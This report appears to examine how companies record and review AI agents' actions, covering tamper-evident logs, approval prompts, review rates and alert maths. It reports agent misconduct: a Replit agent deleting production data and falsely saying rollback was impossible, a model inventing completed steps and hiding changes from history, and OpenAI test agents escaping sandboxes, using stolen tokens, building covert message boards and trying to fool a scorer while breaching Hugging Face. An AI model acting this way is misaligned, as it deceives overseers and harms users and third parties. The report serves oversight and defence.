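*aiAuthZ* suggests saving the latest hash in storage that blocks changes for a set period, or in a transparency log, a public list that people can add to but not edit. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) proposes a blockchain. The company has to save the hash often, because entries added after one save have no protection until the next. If it saves the hash at 10:00 and 11:00, someone could rewrite a 10:10 entry at any time before 11:00 without detection.

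The saved hash also protects the end of the log. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes software for screening AI agents' genetic designs for biosecurity risks, points out that the beginning of a valid chain is itself a valid chain. If someone deletes entry 3, the first two entries still pass every check. To notice the deletion, the reviewer needs the latest hash or the number of entries from an independent source.

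To check one entry in a hash chain, an outsider has to recalculate every hash from that entry to the latest. A Merkle tree is faster. The system hashes each entry, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash, the root, is left. With four entries, someone who has entry 2 and a trusted copy of the root needs only two more hashes to check that the entry is in the log: the hash of entry 1, and the combined hash of entries 3 and 4. Each doubling of the log adds one hash, so a log of a million entries needs about 20, or 640 bytes with SHA-256. The company can prove to a supplier that an entry was in the log without showing the supplier any others.

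Removing an entry to delete personal data breaks a hash chain. *aiAuthZ* avoids this by computing each row's hash from a fingerprint of its content instead of the content itself. It can then erase a prompt that contains a password, and the chain still shows that the agent made the call and whether the system allowed it.

### Why a chain can't detect an omission

A hash chain protects only the entries added to it. Zhao proves this by comparing two possible histories. In one, an agent sends emails *a* and *b*, both with approval. In the other, it also sends email *c* without approval and leaves it out of the log. The logs, hashes and signatures are identical in both cases, and so is any copy of the latest hash held by another company. Checking these records alone therefore cannot show whether the agent sent *c*.

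A mail gateway's log could reveal emails missing from an agent's log, because every outgoing email has to pass through the gateway. In one of Zhao's examples, the agent's signed log passes every check and lists three emails, while the gateway's log lists four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that wasn't logged, its log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the account. The reviewer needs another record to find out who sent the fourth email.

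*Hearsay* (2026) tests a second record of this kind for agents. It assumes that the harness, the software that runs the agent, may omit events from its record or add false ones. But the harness has to call the model, so a separate program can log every request and reply. That program keeps a hash-chained ledger outside the harness, and a public service timestamps the latest row.

The test compares the two records and counts anything in the ledger but missing from the harness's record as an omission. Text that appears only in the harness's record counts as an invention or a rewrite, unless it is on a short list of exceptions for text the harness may legitimately add. According to Zhao, this caught all 28 omissions and inventions that the researchers planted, while a hash chain over the harness's own record caught none. The chain failed because the harness calculates the hashes from whatever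 it writes to the record.

### What the proposals have tested

Many proposals from 2025 and 2026 recommend signed or chained logs for agents, but the evidence for them varies. *AGENTSAFE* (Khan, Joyce and Habiba, 2025) calls for signed action logs within a broad governance framework. Its listed contributions are a framework, an evaluation method and a set of mechanisms, but they don't include a working system or measurements. The paper may be useful as a list of requirements, but it doesn't show that a company could meet them.

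*Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) tests a working chain that uses an HMAC, a hash that also depends on a secret key. Someone who can edit the log but doesn't have the key can't rebuild the chain. The test included 100 changes of each of five kinds, such as deleting or reordering entries, and the system detected all 500.

Repeating each change 100 times adds little, because an HMAC makes detecting these changes practically certain. Each log also had only ten entries. None of the five changes removed the last entry, and a chain can't detect that removal without a saved hash or count. The key also has to stay out of the agent's reach, or the agent could sign false entries.

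*BioFirewall* openly acknowledges this kind of weakness in the software its developers released. The software keeps a hash-chained log, but the same administrator controls both the log and the program that checks it. The software can send the latest hash elsewhere, but the developers don't run an outside store to receive it, so the protection depends on each customer setting one up.

*Hearsay*'s comparison is the most useful of these results because it tests for omissions as well as edits. But it includes only 28 planted faults, and each record format needs its own rule for dividing the file into comparable pieces. The rules are short, at 15 to 26 lines, but someone has to update them when a vendor changes its format.

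### The agent's own account of its work

An exact record of what an agent wrote can also mislead readers about what happened. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an application with the AI agent on Replit, a coding platform. The agent deleted data from his live production database during a freeze that was supposed to prevent changes.

Both sides confirmed the main facts. In a post dated 20 July, which NDTV reproduces, Replit's chief executive Amjad Masad wrote that the agent had deleted production data and that this "should never be possible". According to Lemkin's posts of 18 July, reproduced by LatestLY, the agent told him after the deletion that a rollback, which restores an earlier version, was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin then found that the rollback worked. Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered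 the data manually, which differs slightly on the method but also contradicts the agent's account.

Tom's Hardware also quotes the agent as saying that it had "destroyed months of work" and had "panicked instead of thinking". The first claim is hard to reconcile with Lemkin's recovery of the data. The agent made the second only when Lemkin later asked for a reason, so it's weak evidence of what caused the deletion.

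According to Fortune, Lemkin thought the agent might have made up its answer about the rollback or might not have known about the recovery options. A full session transcript could help distinguish these. If it showed no search for backups before the agent said there were none, the agent had no basis for the claim. But the transcript would also accurately record the false claim. Someone who read only the agent's messages might give up on the data, and the backups could expire before anyone tried them.

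*Hearsay* found a similar problem even with an independent ledger. Most of what examiners cited from the ledger was the agent's own words, and the ledger can only show that the agent produced them. Examiners with the ledger also answered no better than those without it, so the researchers use a program to compare the records.

Records of approvals can be misleading in the same way. In another of Zhao's examples, the agent's chat interface records that a user confirmed an email, but the authorization server, whose log is complete, has no matching approval. The user may well have confirmed the email, but that doesn't meet the firm's policy, which requires an approval on the server that names the recipient and the attachment.

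Newer models may make fewer false statements about their work, but reviewers should still check an agent's statement that the tests passed against the test system's own record. Anthropic reports that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview tended to misrepresent its work, for example by inventing steps it said it had completed. Anthropic also reports that such misleading claims have become less common.

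### Keeping the recorder out of the agent's reach

In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports that an earlier version of the model once hid changes it had made by keeping them out of a repository's history. Anthropic found no clear cases of such concealment in the final version.

The recorder should therefore be outside the agent's control. The agent shouldn't be able to edit or delete entries, change the logging settings, use the key that signs the log, or reach a service by a route the recorder doesn't cover. By this standard, GitHub's audit log is better evidence than the repository's history, because the history is part of what a coding agent works on. The warehouse's log is good evidence if the agent's service account can only run queries, but not if an administrator has given the account full control.

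Hooks and telemetry on a developer's laptop are weaker because the agent often runs with the developer's permissions and may be able to change the scripts or settings that record it. A company can reduce the risk by keeping those scripts and settings in files that only an administrator can edit. Recording on the vendor's servers avoids this problem, but the company then has to trust the vendor.

People who build agents shouldn't control the logs either. In the Copilot Studio case, an employee with permission to edit an agent could also turn off its conversation log.

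Claude Tag's Agent Proxy is outside Claude's sandbox, but the network export still has gaps. Zhao recommends that operators send important actions through a component the agent doesn't control, have that component write a second record, and regularly compare the two. The comparison has to match individual entries. If the agent's record and the warehouse's both list 412 queries for the week, a missing query and a duplicate could be cancelling each other out. Because the second record adds data about employees, Zhao would keep only the fields needed to check the rule.

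How complete the second record has to be depends on what the company wants to prove. Suppose its rule is that the agent may change code only when a member of the owning team asks. To show that the agent broke the rule, the company needs only one recorded change and a complete record of requests that contains none for that change. To show that the agent never broke it, the company needs evidence that the log includes every change the agent made and that the agent had no other way to change the code.

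## How people review agent activity, and how much they catch

A complete record that the agent can't alter is useful only if somebody reads it and notices what is wrong. People can check an agent's work before it acts, while it runs or after it finishes. Studies from 2026 suggest that they miss many problems at each point and are often confident that they haven't.

### Approval prompts

An approval prompt pauses the agent until a person allows or refuses an action. ChatGPT workspace agents request approval before writing to an app by default, but OpenAI lets builders choose "Never ask" or, for some apps, set separate rules for particular actions. If the agent in Dana's channel had been a workspace agent and the ticket tracker had supported separate rules, the builder could have let the agent comment freely but required approval before it changed a ticket's status. Tomas might then have had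 a chance to explain that he only wanted a comment.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so this doesn't prove that users are careless. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, which suggests that they look harder at a plan than at a single command, though a plan also gives them more to disagree with.

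Many users turn off approval prompts altogether. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips them. An earlier Anthropic study, from February 2026, found that this becomes more common with experience. According to The Decoder, a news site about AI, new users let the agent run without prompts in about 20% of sessions. An unofficial summary on jc-aiwiki gives a figure above 40% for users with at least 750 sessions, and reports that the rate of user interruptions rises from 5% to about 9%. Experienced users may be watching the work and stepping in when something looks wrong, instead of approving each step, though they still don't step in often.

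Anthropic also tested whether people notice a dangerous request. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and didn't tell them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

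Anthropic gave the same commands to the classifier in Claude Code's "auto mode", an automated check that replaces most prompts. The classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89%. Testers caught only six of the commands it allowed, so the two checks together would have stopped 943.

The experiment probably exaggerates how careless developers are, since the testers weren't working on their own code and had little to lose. Anthropic also has an interest in the result and doesn't report how many harmless commands the classifier would have blocked. The software developer Simon Willison accepts that people tire of confirming actions, but points out that the classifier still let 11% of the dangerous commands through. Even so, given the drop from 17% to 5%, a reviewer who sees an approval in a log should take it as little more than a record of a click if the user had already answered 50 prompts.

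Prompts can also be hard to understand. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't give the user enough information. For example, a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code is in that file.

One remedy is to ask for approval less often. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that running Claude Code in a sandbox, with automatic approval for actions inside it, reduced approval prompts by 84%. This is safe only if the sandbox is configured correctly. Another remedy is to ask for approval of a whole plan, which fits the higher rejection rate for plans. However, the agent may later depart from the plan after a person approves it.

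### Watching a run and stopping it

A company can also monitor agents while they work. GitHub's *Monitoring agentic activity in your enterprise* describes an AI Controls page that shows the three most recent agent sessions and links to a filterable list of all sessions from the last 24 hours. The instructions explain how to find a session but not how to stop one, so an administrator who sees a problem may have to go to another page to stop the session.

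In Claude Tag, people in the channel can redirect the agent by replying in its thread. They can also ask Claude to list the channel's scheduled jobs and disable one, according to Anthropic. This relies on the agent to carry out the request. Revoking its credentials would avoid that reliance, but would also stop the agent's other work.

People can't realistically watch an agent throughout a long task. The session in Dana's channel lasted more than six hours, mostly spent waiting for tests. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular AI users for *Looks Fine to Me*, and one described scrolling through YouTube while a coding agent worked. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), several software practitioners said they skipped the reasoning an agent displayed because there was too much of it or it took too long to read.

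People can lose track of what an agent is doing even while they watch it. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied people supervising agents that operate a screen, with the agent's written plan in one panel and its actions in another. Eight participants described switching between the panels, and they often missed actions because the screen changed quickly. A list of live sessions is probably most useful when an alert or a colleague has already pointed to the session that needs attention.

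### The screens administrators use afterwards

GitHub's AI Controls page also links to the audit log. If Copilot had made the timeout change, its session would no longer be on the 24-hour list by Wednesday evening, but the audit log would still have the events.

Only an organisation's Owners can open Claude Tag's Activity page, and it doesn't list one-time requests like Tomas's. It could help them catch the supplier's hidden instruction, though, because an Owner who read Claude's saved notes might notice a strange rule about time limits.

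OpenAI's Agent Analytics page has less detail. It shows how many different people have used a workspace agent and how many runs it has had over time. A sudden rise could prompt an administrator to investigate, but a harmful run is counted the same way as a harmless one. The company needs the compliance logs to find out what happened in a particular run.

GitLab's dashboard shows sessions from several vendors' agents in one place, but reviewers still have to decide which of perhaps hundreds of sessions to open.

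### Reviewing agents' pull requests

A pull request has a built-in point for review, since someone normally has to merge it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examined how that review changed at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year by using AI. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

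The rate of pull requests per developer roughly doubled, though He and colleagues, in their main estimate, attribute only about a 1.5-fold increase to the developers' use of AI. The total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level and the number of reviewers to 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle.

| Share of pull requests | Before the target | By the end of the study |
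|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |
| A human review with a written comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | About 50% | About 50% |

The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. An approval without comment can follow a careful review, but the record doesn't show whether the reviewer spent an hour on the code or ten seconds.

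The share of the company's pull requests that undid an earlier one fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature soon after merging AI-written code. The researchers take this as evidence against a sudden fall in quality, but these measures would miss outages and faults that take months to appear. The AI reviewers may have caught what people no longer did, or the lost comments may not have mattered much. The study can't distinguish between these explanations.

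In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests in public GitHub repositories that at least 100 users had starred (roughly, bookmarked). They found no recorded review for 61% of the pull requests. Of those with a review, 59% had only AI reviewers and 10% had only human reviewers.

Much of the difference in review rates between agents' and people's pull requests comes from the repositories, so it doesn't necessarily mean that people pay less attention to agents' work. In repositories that had pull requests from both, 71% of the agents' requests had a review, compared with 65% of the people's. Duma and colleagues' counts imply that a person took part in reviewing about 30% of the agents' requests and 31% of the people's. However, about 26% of human comments on agents' requests were instructions to an AI agent,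 such as a command to fix a failed check, compared with under 2% on people's requests.

A maintainer can read a change and merge it without writing anything, so a pull request with no recorded review may still have been read. The reason for a rejection can also go unrecorded. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), a study of 11,048 closed agent pull requests, found no visible reason for 33.1% of the rejected ones.

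### Careful readers miss faults too

More time for review would help, but experiments suggest that people can check an agent's work and still approve mistakes. Dissanayake and colleagues gave 36 programmers six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a fault that made the automatic checks fail in two, and had a fault that the checks didn't detect in the other two. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality.

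Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden faults for which the researchers had a result, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 misses, the participant rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Someone reviewing the agent's pull request in the running example is in a similar position, because all the tests have passed and the doubt is about whether the limit should have changed at all.

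Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden faults and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The share of faults fixed rose from 28% in the first half to 51% in the second, after participants had seen how their first three solutions performed. Practice may explain some of the improvement, but the improvement is still a reason to tell reviewers what they missed.

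A visible failure seemed to make people more careful only briefly. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden faults that came immediately after a task with failed checks, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group is small, and the researchers found no overall difference between hidden faults before and after a visible failure. Still, the pattern fits the finding that people refuse fewer dangerous commands after a long run of harmless ones.

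Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tested how well people check an agent's trace, its step-by-step account of a task. They used Magentic-UI, a web-browsing research system from Microsoft. In their first study, an agent ordering pizza for one participant logged that it had added three items to the cart. The participant read the log and believed it, but the cart contained only two.

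The team then built a new display, which listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions and linked each to the relevant step. Twelve people each checked four results with the old display and four with the new one. They judged 73% of the results correctly with the old display and 77% with the new one, a difference of two judgments out of 48. The published breakdown implies that they caught 13 of 24 wrong results with each display.

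People found errors faster with the new display, in an average of 230 seconds instead of 271. But they were also more confident when they accepted a wrong result, averaging 4.8 out of 7 instead of 3.6. The study is too small to show how much the design helped, but it suggests that a company shouldn't judge a review screen by whether reviewers like it or feel more confident in their decisions.

### How much a sample catches

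A company whose agents perform 10,000 actions a day can't have people read all of them. At two minutes per action, a reviewer would need nearly seven hours to read a random 2%, or 200 actions.

Let *s* be the share of actions that the reviewer reads and *d* the probability that they notice a fault in an action they do read. The chance of catching any particular fault is *sd*, and the chance of missing it is 1 − *sd*. If there are *k* independent faults, the chance of missing them all is (1 − *sd*)^*k*, so the chance of catching at least one is

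1 − (1 − *sd*)^*k*

With *s* = 0.02 and *d* = 0.5, *sd* is 0.01, which gives these results:

| Faults (*k*) | Chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | About 10% |
| 50 | About 39% |
| 300 | About 95% |

Random sampling can therefore reveal a mistake that an agent makes repeatedly, but it is very unlikely to catch a single bad action. The value of *d* may also be too high. If reviewers noticed faults as rarely as Anthropic's testers refused the dangerous command, the chance of detection with 50 faults would fall from 39% to about 13%.

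It is also generous to assume that the reviewer's chance of recognising each mistake is independent. If an agent makes the same subtle mistake 50 times, a reviewer who doesn't recognise it the first time probably won't recognise it the second. In the extreme case, there is a 50% chance that the reviewer always recognises this kind of mistake and a 50% chance that they never do. The chance of catching at least one of the 50 is then about 32%, and it can't rise above 50% however many mistakes there are or however much the reviewer reads. Adding a second reviewer with a different background would help more than giving one reviewer a larger sample.

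Ranking actions by consequence makes better use of the same seven hours. The company could review permission changes, deletions, payments and messages to outsiders first. If a fault is among the top 200 actions, the reviewer will certainly read it, so the chance of catching it rises from 1% to 50%. The reviewer will never read a fault that is ranked lower, which is a good reason to keep part of the time for a random sample. In the running example, a ranking might well put the longer test limit near the bottom, although that change could let a slow checkout page reach customers.

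Sampling can also test whether people understand the work they are responsible for. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes that independent auditors at AI companies pick a piece of research or code and ask its human contributors to explain it without AI help. If they couldn't, work on it would stop until they could. An auditor might ask Dana's team why ten seconds is an acceptable limit, which can't be determined from the log. The proposal is untested and would take experts' time, but people might read more carefully if they knew they could be asked to explain the work.

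### Alerts when harmful actions are rare

Software can examine every action and alert a person only to suspicious ones, but even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when harmful actions are rare. Suppose a company's agents perform 100,000 actions a day, 10 of them harmful. A detector that catches 99% of harmful actions (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones would produce about 10 correct alerts and 1,000 false ones each day.

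| | Actions | Alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 10 | About 10 |
| Harmless | 99,990 | About 1,000 |
| Total | 100,000 | About 1,010 |

Only about one alert in a hundred is real. Reviewing the alerts at five minutes each would take ten or eleven people a full working day. The experiments on approval prompts suggest that so many false alarms would make reviewers less attentive. For half the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,000.

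Slack's audit log marks some events as anomalies, such as an unusual number of downloads, which can reduce how much a company has to review. In an engineering post, Slack says that anomalies are typically at least a hundred times rarer than ordinary log entries and that companies shouldn't generally treat a single one as an incident. Several anomalies together are more telling. Slack also suggests comparing the number of anomalies with past activity. If no user has ever had more than three download anomalies in a day, a fourth is worth investigating. Slack doesn't report how many real incidents this approach catches.

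Combining signals can considerably reduce false alarms. If a second check caught 99% of the harmful actions in the example and wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless ones, about ten real alerts and ten false ones would remain. That works only if the two checks make their mistakes independently, which is unlikely if both react to the same thing, such as fast automated access.

Slack can automatically sign a user out on every device when it detects certain anomalies. It does this by default for data scraping and for access through Tor, a network that hides a user's location. Administrators can add other triggers, including excessive downloads and an unexpected volume of requests. These sign-outs don't apply to Slack apps, so if an agent with its own app account, such as Claude Tag, started copying every channel it could read, somebody would have to notice and stop it.

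An agent that works through Dana's account raises the opposite problem, because its normal behaviour may look like scraping and get Dana signed out. An administrator can exclude her from the automatic response, but it would then not protect her if someone stole her login. If the agent has a separate account, the company can compare its behaviour with what is normal for that agent.

### Having a model read the log

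Companies increasingly use AI to review what other AI has done. The company in He et al. moved much of its code review to AI, and Claude Code's auto mode uses AI to review commands. Models don't tire the way people do. In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier's performance did not change with session length.

Summaries are a different use because a person reads them and decides. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that summaries of an agent's steps were easier to read but could hide errors in individual steps. In their final study, they wrote the notes for the new display by hand but based them on the agent's own reasoning. If the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement, the display showed a green tick beside that requirement. The ticks may help explain why people were more confident when they were wrong.

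An agent that summarises its own session may repeat false claims it made earlier. A separate model that reads the tool calls and results could catch those claims, but it could also make mistakes or follow an instruction hidden in the text it reads.

An imperfect summary can still be useful, even though checking it fully means reading the log. Suppose a model leaves out 30% of faults, and a reviewer who reads every summary notices half of the rest. The chance of catching a single fault is 0.7 × 0.5, or 35%, compared with 1% for the random sample. These numbers are invented, and the comparison is fair only if the reviewer spends far less time per action on summaries than on the sample. The omissions may also not be random. If the model always leaves out the same kind of fault, a reviewer who relies on its summaries will never see that kind.

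To keep the check manageable, each statement in the summary can link to the tool call it describes, so the reviewer can open the calls behind doubtful statements. Ordinary software can check simple facts, such as whether a query ran or how many records changed. The reviewer can also read a random sample of full transcripts, including ones the model considered harmless, to find out what the model leaves out.

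Dana's company can test the whole arrangement by planting faults, as Anthropic's vendor did with its dangerous prompt. Bodkin and colleagues describe a related proposal, "oversight red-teaming", in which an organisation directs an AI system to subvert its research process and checks whether its oversight systems detect it. The company could use the planted faults to estimate *d* for its own reviewers, with and without summaries.

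### What can be undone

If the company can reverse an action after finding a fault, logging it and reviewing the log promptly may be enough. Otherwise, someone has to check the action before the agent takes it.

*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, calls rollback the rarest capability in the systems it covers. Reversing an effect outside the system, such as a payment or deletion, is rarer still. *Parallax* (2026), a proposed design for agent software, would save a copy of a file or database record before any destructive change. It recommends human approval for irreversible actions in outside systems, including sending emails that the agent can't unsend.

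Many actions are only partly reversible. For agents like the one in Dana's channel, the position might be as follows.

| Action | What can be undone afterwards | Where to put the check |
|---|---|---|
| Propose a code change | Everything, by closing the pull request | Review before merging |
| Merge and release a code change | The code, but not its effect on customers in the meantime | Approval before merging |
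| Change a ticket's status | The status, but not work that colleagues have already started | Log, unless the status triggers something important |
| Post in a Slack channel | The message, but not what people have read | Log for routine posts; approval for sensitive data |
| Grant someone access | The permission, but not what they did with it | Approval |
| Delete a table | The data, if a usable backup exists | Approval, and a backup first |
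| Send an email to a customer | Usually nothing | Approval |

Once an agent runs a query, it may be too late to prevent harm, although the table lists reading data as harmless until the agent shares it. In the case of the finance chief's agent, people in the channel could see the salaries before anybody reviewed the log. Restricting what the agent can read is safer than relying on reviewers to catch the query.

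*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts agents' tools into five classes of reversibility, using rules that depend on what the agent asks the tool to do. Experiments with files, databases and web browsers showed that recovery depends on whether someone saved the earlier state, what has changed since, and the recovery method. Delay can therefore make a reversible action irreversible. If a colleague has edited the same record since the agent's mistake, restoring the old copy will also erase the colleague's work.

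Software could also use the classes to decide when to ask for approval. On 2,158 recorded runs, Waghmare and Sufi's software would have required approval for the relevant action in all 29 runs with an attributable attack. A simpler rule, based on whether a tool reads or writes, would have done so in 18. Their software added nine approval requests across 1,209 harmless runs. If that held in everyday use, people might see few enough requests to read them properly.

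The difficulty is classifying the tools correctly. Their draft list covers 536 tools, and for 118 of the 481 they could compare, its rating differed from the one implied by the tool's description. They acknowledge that having one AI-assisted reviewer check some of the ratings does not amount to independent agreement. If a company wrongly marks a tool as reversible, the agent will use it without asking, and the reviewer will find the mistake in the log only after it is too late to undo the action.

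## What the records showed in the incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, in environments that should have kept them off the internet and away from each other. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Several teams later reconstructed it from different records, so it's possible to compare what each could establish.

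This case is atypical of agents at work because the agents were trying to hack something from the start and OpenAI had turned off safeguards that its products use. But the investigators worked with familiar material, including security logs, session transcripts, and accounts that many agents shared.

### The victim's records

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company uses a language model to sort its security telemetry and detected the attack from several correlated signals. It then had AI agents analyse a log of more than 17,000 events to work out what the attacker had done.

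*More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a later, more detailed timeline from Hugging Face. It covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, which the company recovered from the attacker's own logs on a code sandbox the attacker had used. Investigators can't count on finding such logs. If the agents had cleared the sandbox, Hugging Face's account of the attack would presumably have been much less detailed.

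These records were good evidence of what happened, but much weaker evidence of who did it. eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack* reports that Hugging Face hadn't determined which language model drove the agents, or whether it was hosted by a provider or one that anyone could download and run.

The logs could also identify the wrong user. The agents used real Hugging Face users' access tokens, which they had found on the public internet, so the company's logs presumably listed some of their requests under those users' names. One agent seeking access to a restricted dataset chose a token because the account behind it looked more established. It used that user's name to be believed, unlike in the running example, where Dana's name ends up on a ticket change by accident.

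That detail comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI let them read the agents' transcripts, including the reasoning.

The two sets of records led to different conclusions about motive. Hugging Face inferred that the attacker wanted to steal the solutions to its test. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it. Many of the agents were already confident that their tasks were impossible, in which case there was no solution to steal. OpenAI's report still describes an attempt to find or steal solutions. Hugging Face's log alone was not enough to choose between the two explanations. Wijk and colleagues'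 explanation seems better supported because they could trace the attack back to earlier messages about the scorer.

### How two companies found they had the same case

On 17 July, the day after the disclosure, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. The activity did not yet appear to be connected to Hugging Face. On 20 July, investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account on another company's service. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, which said it had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to the attack.

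*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) identifies this as the moment OpenAI learned it was responsible. The matching credential wasn't conclusive by itself, since two intruders can steal the same one. But Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account, and three such matches are hard to explain as coincidence.

In Graeber's staged invoice case, one company's logs contained all the identifiers. Here, OpenAI and Hugging Face each had half of the evidence, and neither could search the other's records. The match depended on somebody at OpenAI contacting Hugging Face, and on Hugging Face having kept enough detail to recognise what that person described.

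The discovery also depended on some luck. The activity that set off the 19 July alert was aimed at OpenAI's own systems, and OpenAI says that activity played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might have taken much longer to find the credentials. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, which relies on unnamed sources, reports that OpenAI noticed only well after the threat was contained and the FBI had been alerted. OpenAI's dates also show that it found out after the attack was over, but its report doesn't make clear when the FBI was alerted.

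### Three earlier warnings

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that OpenAI missed or didn't act on. Three of the signs in OpenAI's report concern its package repository, a server from which the agents could install software. The agents had found they could also leave each other messages there.

Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using this improvised message board and reaching the internet when it wasn't allowed to. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about network scanning, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run. They saw that its agents were using the repository as a message board, but the staff on call advised that the run didn't have to stop.

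Late on 4 July, the agents' heavy use of the repository took it offline. The next day, after another alert, responders found an unauthorised administrator account. They shut down the repository, kept a copy of its storage and built a new one. OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July, and by 8 July the agents had a new message board.

More logging wouldn't have changed the decision of 27 June, because the responders already knew which test was responsible and roughly what its agents were doing. According to OpenAI, even in early July the leaders in charge of detection and response didn't know about the message board or how significant the agents' communication was. The company had the information, but it hadn't reached people who would have treated it as a reason to stop.

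OpenAI has since expanded its use of monitors that read agents' reasoning and actions. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor raising a concern, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that such an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This rule addresses what went wrong in June by making a pause the default when staff are unsure. It could also interrupt legitimate work, because some of the alerts would be false alarms.

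OpenAI claims its current monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI already knew about the incident when it improved its detection of this kind of behaviour. The person who got the page also might not have stopped the run.

### Matching messages to agents

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between 29 July and 16 August, and published their report on 26 August. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the new message board, and that about 700 of those agents had joined the attack.

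To reach those figures, the investigators started with a copy of the board that contained 1.2 million entries. Most were fragments, because the agents had split each file into hundreds or thousands of pieces. Once the investigators had put the pieces together, they had about 6,000 files and 63,000 other messages, plus some entries they couldn't classify.

The board did not reliably record who wrote each message. Agents signed messages with names they had made up, such as PHASEONE10841, which one agent based on its task number. To identify a message's author, the investigators had to search the agents' transcripts for the tool call that posted it.

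To test whether the transcripts were complete, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the tool call behind each one. OpenAI had initially given them about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. Fifteen of the 100 messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could identify who had written only three of them. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and identified the writers of six. It then repeated the test with about 300 messages about the attack and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

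OpenAI then searched for every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the board, which brought the total to about 1,300. The investigators ran the test again with a new sample:

| Result | Messages out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Found the agent and the exact tool call | 93 |
| Found the likely agent, but not the exact action | 6 |
| Found neither | 1 |

The investigators concluded that the agents in this set were responsible for "well over 95%" of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts captured a bit over 90% of it. The sample alone doesn't quite support the first figure, because with 99 successes out of 100, the usual 95% confidence interval extends down to about 94.6%. The test also can't detect an agent that took part without posting. The agents sometimes communicated elsewhere, for example through files on outside services, though the investigators think this was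 a small minority of the traffic.

Without this test, the investigators could have assumed that the first set of transcripts was complete. Any company that stores transcripts could run a similar test. Dana's employer could pick 100 random entries from the warehouse's log of the agent's queries and look for the matching tool call in its transcripts. If it finds only 30, it will know that most of the record is missing before it needs that record to investigate an incident.

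### Working out when each action happened

The transcripts also gave no times for individual actions, only approximate start and end times for each session. OpenAI said it couldn't feasibly reconstruct these in the time available. The investigators estimated when actions happened from moments when an agent happened to see the time, for example because it had run a command that prints the date.

Suppose an agent saw the time at *t*₁ and again at *t*₂, with *n* steps from the first to the second. The estimated time of step *k* is

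*t*₁ + (*k*/*n*)(*t*₂ − *t*₁)

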